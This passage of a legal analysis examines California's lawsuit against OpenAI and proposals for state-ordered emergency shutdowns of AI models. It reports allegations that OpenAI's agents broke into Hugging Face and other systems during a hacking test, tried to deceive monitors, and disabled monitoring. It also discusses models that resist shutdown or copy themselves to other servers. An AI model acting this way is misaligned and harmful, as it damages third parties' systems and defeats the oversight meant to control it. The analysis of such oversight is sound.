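The deception claim has the strongest connection to California. It resembles the securities case against Diamond Multimedia, in which executives made false statements from San Jose.

The claim about testing is more vulnerable to the UCL's territorial limit. OpenAI could compare its choice of a weak test environment to Oracle's mistaken pay policy, which was not unlawful until Oracle failed to pay someone. On this view, OpenAI broke no law until its agents entered someone else's computer, perhaps in another state. Bonta could respond that OpenAI's staff should have been watching the agents, and that if those staff were in San Francisco, their failure happened there. He could also argue that testing a dangerous model without proper oversight violates the UCL even if no agent escapes, because the law covers unfair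 practices as well as unlawful ones.

The nuisance claim depends most on who suffered the harm. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and the health data belonged to the Australian government. Reuters reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. Bonta would therefore need evidence of specific disruptions in California, such as a Fresno company losing access to its files. Without it, his claim would rest on the risk of future attacks.

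An order to test safely raises a different problem, because OpenAI would have to obey it in Texas too. The court has power over OpenAI wherever it runs its tests, but in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state may not impose economic sanctions on a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI could rely on that principle if, for instance, the court required a person to watch every test in real time, because Texas has no such requirement. Bonta could more easily defend an order to prevent break-ins, since unauthorised access to computers is illegal throughout the country.

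### Why the state may not have used SB 53

News reports on the lawsuit mention only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. SB 53 could still play a part, because a violation of it could support the unfair competition claim. But the requested penalties suggest that the state is not seeking the much larger penalties available under SB 53 itself.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. Losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack don't mention any, so OpenAI may not have had to report it on this ground.

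The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. SB 53 defines such a risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The known effects of the July attack seem far smaller.

SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers fits the case best. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. The provision's exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not help OpenAI, because the July test measured hacking ability. But the state would need expert evidence that the behaviour showed a materially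 greater catastrophic risk, which would leave OpenAI plenty to dispute.

The definition of a critical safety incident is less relevant to SB 53's other duties. According to Smalley, the state alleges that OpenAI flouted its own policies. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 whether or not there was a critical safety incident. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on an incident either.

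Bonta may have had practical reasons to avoid these provisions. The UCL clearly allows a court to order changes, which SB 53's penalty provision does not. OpenAI could also defend its statements under SB 53 as reasonable and made in good faith. The state may not yet have the internal documents needed to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework. The state could ask to add an SB 53 claim if discovery produces them.

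### How the headquarters helped

A San Francisco court has general jurisdiction over OpenAI, so it can hear claims about tests in Texas and break-ins in Australia. Myrow, a journalist who covers Silicon Valley, describes being OpenAI's home state as California's advantage. OpenAI could not escape the case by moving, because general jurisdiction normally depends on where a company is based when the suit begins.

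OpenAI will also find it hard to move the case to federal court. Defendants can often do this if the opposing party is from another state, but a state government doesn't count as a citizen of any state for this purpose. The known claims are based on state law too. California state judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions on art royalties and medical waste, although OpenAI could still cite them as persuasive.

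The location of OpenAI's headquarters helped the state less with its investigation. Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to his office. The state alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling, and says that it briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. A California court could have ordered a fuller response to the subpoena. Suing gave the state wider powers of discovery, though the judge can limit them.

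Bonta also has reasons to be cautious with a local company. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

OpenAI's history as a charity gave California more influence over it than over most other developers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which later set up a for-profit business under its control. In 2025 it wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations urged Attorney General Rob Bonta to intervene, arguing in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation that he had authority to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In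 its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work.

After months of review, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, cites his power to supervise charities, including those formed in other states that do business or hold assets in California. His authority therefore did not depend on where OpenAI had its headquarters, and a charity run from Nevada with a large endowment in Los Angeles could also come under his supervision. But OpenAI's presence in San Francisco left little doubt that the law applied.

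The agreement includes several safety terms:

- On safety and security, directors of the new company, OpenAI Group, must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety of model development and deployment, and has an effective right to approve the company's actions in this area.
- The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
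- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
- The non-profit must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over the restructuring, considers the limit on directors the most important of 20 concessions that OpenAI made to California and Delaware. The committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped the July attack, which happened during testing. The committee could perhaps have rejected the test plan under its right of approval, but the agreement doesn't mention individual tests.

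Bonta's complaint that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety comes close to accusing its directors of breaking their promise to consider only the mission. News reports do not say that he is suing under the agreement. He might need board papers to show what the directors considered, and the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could order OpenAI to keep its promises. The agreement also preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so it does not prevent this lawsuit.

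OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is qualified. The agreement says that the non-profit and the company will have their headquarters in the state, subject to the non-profit's mission and the directors' duties under Delaware law. The non-profit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the non-profit's expense to review the plan, but the agreement does not expressly let him block it. He might have time to sue within those three weeks, but the case would be very unlikely to finish by then.

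Delaware obtained similar promises because OpenAI is incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes and a requirement that at least two of the non-profit's directors stay off the company's board. Neither state could use the same power to bargain with Anthropic, Google or Meta, which have no parent charity.

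### What other states have done

Other states acted on the July attack before California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. On August 4, 2026, a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter demanding more openness. The letter cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions by the agents (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The states also told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Myrow. They argued that OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe created an imminent risk of substantial harm to their residents. The letter is not a court order, and the states did not have to prove this claim to send it.

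The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further that month with a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law, ordering OpenAI to produce documents about the attack. The subpoena named six OpenAI entities, together with their parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, so the state didn't have to guess which company held a document. California's lawsuit names only OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, but it also includes 100 unnamed defendants, which makes it easier to add a subsidiary if one turns out to have run the tests.

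Alabama's subpoena shows that a state can begin investigating an AI company headquartered elsewhere, but it could need a court's help to get answers. If OpenAI refused to comply, an Alabama court would have to decide whether it had specific jurisdiction over the company, and OpenAI would argue that an experiment run from San Francisco had nothing to do with its sales in Alabama. A California court would not have to consider that objection because OpenAI is headquartered in California.

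States where OpenAI is not headquartered have mostly sued over its products. The Florida Attorney General sued in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. In October, eight states brought cases alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. These suits can rely on the product's effects on people in each state, so the locations of OpenAI's headquarters and test computers don't matter much.

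Alabama could probably make a similar argument about deception. If OpenAI misled its customers in Mobile about how safely it tested its models, the claim would relate to its business there. A nuisance claim would be harder, because Alabama would need to show a threat to people or organisations in the state. Alabama would have a strong case if agents disrupted a hospital in Birmingham, but it could not rely on the managers and engineers in San Francisco to connect the testing with Alabama.

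## The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown

Bonta needs a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, because no California official can order a developer to switch a model off. In the week Bonta sued, Governor Newsom's administration proposed creating that power. The proposal appears in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report by the California Government Operations Agency, which four outside experts advised. The report's proposals have no legal force unless the Legislature enacts them.

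The report grew out of an executive order that Newsom signed on September 18, 2026. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists four ideas he wanted the state to consider: placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories, having outsiders verify developers' filings, creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, and classifying losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack as critical safety incidents. The order did not itself require a kill switch, as Asianet Newsable's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* points out. A governor can direct state agencies, but imposing new duties on private companies generally requires a statute.

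### What the report recommends

The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

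The state would license the organisations that do the testing and could revoke their licences. CalMatters reports that officials might also assign auditors to developers instead of letting them choose their own. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and contractors.

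The disclosure duties raise few new territorial problems, because a developer can prepare its reports in San Francisco. Standards for training and a cap on automated research are harder to defend, because they would regulate computation that takes place mostly in other states. A developer could cite the art and medical waste cases against them.

A shutdown order raises the same legal problem and also a practical one, because someone has to stop the machines, perhaps within hours. Under the proposal, the developer would be responsible first for containing a dangerous model, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least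 restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

Each developer would also need a tested plan for containing its models. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that developers would write these plans with their cloud providers and that the plans would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

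Press accounts of the report barely mention location. Al Bayan comes closest, saying the report acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on independent outside servers. "Outside" here seems to mean outside the developer's control, so the server could be in California or in another state.

The bill will have to define which developers it covers. If it copies SB 53's definitions, its text will contain no territorial limit. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature, describes a proposed ballot measure that would have created a state commission to regulate companies of a certain scale that conduct substantial AI research and development in California. That test would probably cover SpaceXAI because of its Palo Alto staff, even if its headquarters are in Texas. It would not cover a developer whose only activity in California is selling its models.

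### From report to bill

On November 23, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislative calendar makes this difficult. The two-year session ended on November 30, and all its unfinished bills lapsed. The new Legislature meets for a few hours on December 7 and then breaks until January 4, when Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW that a special session in December was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026).

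No bill to create the shutdown power appears to have been before the Legislature in early December. Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name the lawmakers, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two senators with related proposals. Josh Becker wants to regulate the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney wants state standards and mandatory safety evaluations. Newsom also promised another executive order to help agencies prepare for the new laws. Becerra has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in law, so the proposal should continue under the next governor.

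### Orders bind people and companies

California officials have no power over the Abilene site itself, so they would have to order the developer to stop the model. An engineer in San Francisco might only need to type a command to stop a training run.

Courts have long used their power over a person to affect things outside their territory. In 1750, the English Court of Chancery ordered Lord Baltimore to carry out an agreement with the Penn family about the border between Maryland and Pennsylvania. The land was across the Atlantic, but Baltimore was in England, where the court could punish him if he refused.

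A California judge could order executives to shut down a model in Texas, but could not send a California sheriff to do it for them. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar limit in *Fall v. Eastin* (1909). A Washington State court had ordered a divorced man to transfer land in Nebraska to his former wife, and when he refused, a court official signed the deed for him. The Supreme Court held that Nebraska did not have to recognise that deed, because the Washington court could put pressure on the man but could not transfer the land itself.

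If a developer ignored an official's shutdown order, the state would have to seek whatever penalty the new law provided or ask a judge to order the developer to comply. The developer would be in contempt of court only if it then ignored the judge's order. California judges can fine someone up to $1,000 for each act of contempt and jail them for up to five days. More usefully, a judge can jail a person who refuses to do something within their power until they do it. This could apply to a company's executives, who are easier to arrest if they live in California.

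The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, could also set much larger fines. A company that defied a federal emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

If the developer has lost control of the model, jail and fines cannot bring about a shutdown, and inability to comply is a defence to contempt. The state would then need someone at the site to switch off the machines or cut the power. Texas officials might agree to help, but their authority to cut off large electricity users may not cover a dangerous model. Texas courts must generally respect final judgments from California, but have no similar duty to enforce a temporary emergency order.

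### Four developers

Meta is the easiest case among the large developers because its headquarters are in Menlo Park and it owns the chips at its Prometheus site in Ohio. A California court can order Meta to stop a model at the Ohio site, and Meta can tell its own staff to turn off the machines if the software doesn't respond. Checking that Meta has obeyed is harder. California could ask for computer logs, but an independent verifier with access to the site would provide better evidence.

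OpenAI rents its chips at Abilene from Oracle. It can normally stop its own models there without Oracle's help. But if agents had the kind of access that Bonta alleges and used it to lock OpenAI out of the accounts it uses to manage the cluster, OpenAI would need Oracle to disconnect the machines. A California judge may not have jurisdiction to order Oracle to do so.

The state could deal with this in advance by requiring OpenAI to put a shutdown clause in its lease. Oracle would then have a contractual duty to its customer to act, whether or not a California court could give it orders. The proposal for containment plans with cloud providers could lead to such clauses. The clauses would need careful drafting where several customers share a site, since cutting power to the whole building would stop everyone's work. Anthropic would also want to limit who could trigger the clause at Colossus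 1, because its landlord there is a competitor.

For a model run by a London subsidiary, California would do best to send the order to the parent company in San Francisco. The parent can instruct the subsidiary and eventually replace directors who refuse, though perhaps not within hours. It can act much faster if it controls the chips. Google probably does, since DeepMind Technologies owns almost no equipment. But if the imaginary developer's London subsidiary rented its own cluster in Norway and its directors refused to stop, California would have little direct power over them. English courts do not generally enforce emergency orders from foreign governments.

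A developer with no California presence would be largely out of reach. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou runs a dangerous model on its own servers. If it sells the model to Californians, a court might have specific jurisdiction and order it to stop, but the laboratory could ignore the order if it had no money or staff in the United States. If the new law covered app stores, California could instead require Apple, which is based in Cupertino, to remove the laboratory's app. That would protect Californians from the app, but the model would still be running in China and could attack a hospital in Fresno.

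The problem is worse if the laboratory has published the model's weights. The laboratory could take down its own copy, but thousands of other people might have downloaded one. California could order people in the state to stop running their copies if it could find those people.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown anywhere in the country. This federal power would overcome the limits on California's authority in Texas, but not in Hangzhou. As drafted, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

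That attack lasted about 60 hours, which also suggests how little time officials might have. Even if California's proposed reporting rule had been in force and OpenAI had noticed the attack immediately, the 48-hour deadline would have fallen only about 12 hours before the attack ended. According to Al Bayan, the proposed rules shorten the deadline to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. In a fast attack, the developer's own containment plan is likely to matter more than a state order.

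### SB 1047 and the owners of computing clusters

Newsom had vetoed a bill that required a kill switch two years earlier, in September 2024. Under SB 1047, by state Senator Scott Wiener, developers would have needed the ability to fully shut down a covered model before they could start training it. Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols but feared that this bill would hold back innovation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

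| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Developers need it before training | No duty | Developers must demonstrate it |
| Power to order a shutdown | A court, if the Attorney General asks | No provision | State officials, subject to court review |
| Owners of computing clusters | Must identify customers and be able to stop their training | No duty | Developers coordinate containment plans with cloud providers |
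| Independent audits | Mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory, by licensed organisations |

The largest territorial difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 concerns computing clusters. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 covers only developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, cluster operators would have had to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. This would have filled the gap at Abilene by giving Oracle its own legal duty to prepare for a shutdown.

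The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined a computing cluster by its networking speed and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, without mentioning its location. About 100,000 H100 chips have that capacity at 16-bit precision, with each chip performing about 10^15 operations a second. Abilene has roughly ten times as much. But a cluster below the threshold could still have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations by running for longer, so capacity was an imperfect way to identify clusters that could train such models.

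As written, the rule for cluster operators could have covered a data center in Texas whose owner and tenants had no connection with California, though a court would probably have narrowed it. Even when the tenant was a San Francisco company, the owner could have compared itself to the auction houses in the art case. Requiring the developer to obtain a shutdown clause is legally safer because the duty falls on a company that California can clearly reach. But the clause might be missing or badly written when the state needs it.

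### Stopping service for everyone

Suppose the imaginary developer's agents start breaking into hospital computers, and California orders the developer to shut down the underlying model. A law firm in Ohio and a factory in Korea would lose the model too, although neither has any connection with California. The developer could argue that one state has switched off a lawful product for the whole world. If all fifty states had the same power, the most cautious state official could shut the model down for everyone.

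The developer would probably make this argument in federal court, where the medical waste decision still binds trial judges in California. It could also cite *BMW v. Gore*, since serving the law firm in Ohio is lawful there. After the pork case, however, an effect on other states would not be enough. The developer would have to show either that the order directly regulated conduct outside California or that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its benefits.

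California could reply that it was protecting its own residents from a company run from San Francisco. Blocking only Californian users would not protect those residents, because AI agents running in Texas can break into a Fresno hospital's computers no matter who sent them. States have won protection from out-of-state dangers before. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two Tennessee smelters whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests and crops.

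The smelter case gives California only limited support, because Georgia had to ask a federal court to stop the smelters, and the court could consider the interests of both states. Under the proposed power, California officials would make the first decision themselves, so quick access to a judge would be very important.

The Constitution sometimes allows the government to order a shutdown before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors order an immediate halt to mining that endangered the public, because the mine's owner could get a prompt review afterwards. California's proposal has a similar structure.

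The state's case for a short shutdown during a real attack seems stronger than its case for the regular testing pauses discussed earlier. The order would burden users elsewhere for less time, and the benefit to Californians would be easier to see. Both advantages would weaken if the shutdown lasted for months or if officials had little evidence of danger. The duty to use the least restrictive measure should also help the state's case. If one group of agents caused the trouble, the state might need the developer to disable only those agents and could leave the law firm's service running.

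### Auditors "in California"

The proposals also depend on auditors, who raise a separate question about location. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI audits. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve some of them as independent verification organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but under SB 813 a completed audit can count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model.

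From January 1, 2029, "no person in California" may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the statute uses the same phrase, a court may have to decide what has to be in California.

A London firm might review the San Francisco developer's safety records by video call. If "in California" describes where the auditor is, the firm does not have to register, though a rival in Berkeley would have to register to do the same work. If the phrase describes where the firm offers or sells the audit, the London firm probably has to register because its customer is in San Francisco. In the Diamond case, the California Supreme Court read "in this state" as describing the place of the unlawful conduct, which gives some support to the second reading.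 That reading would also stop auditors from avoiding the rules by working remotely.

Enforcing the rule against the London firm would still be awkward. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General, but removal has no effect on a firm that never registered. The November proposals would make enforcement easier by requiring developers to use only approved auditors. The London firm would then need a California licence to get the work, and the state could revoke that licence without suing the firm in Britain. The developer would have to give the firm access to its models and, for tests at Abilene, get Oracle's permission to let the firm in.
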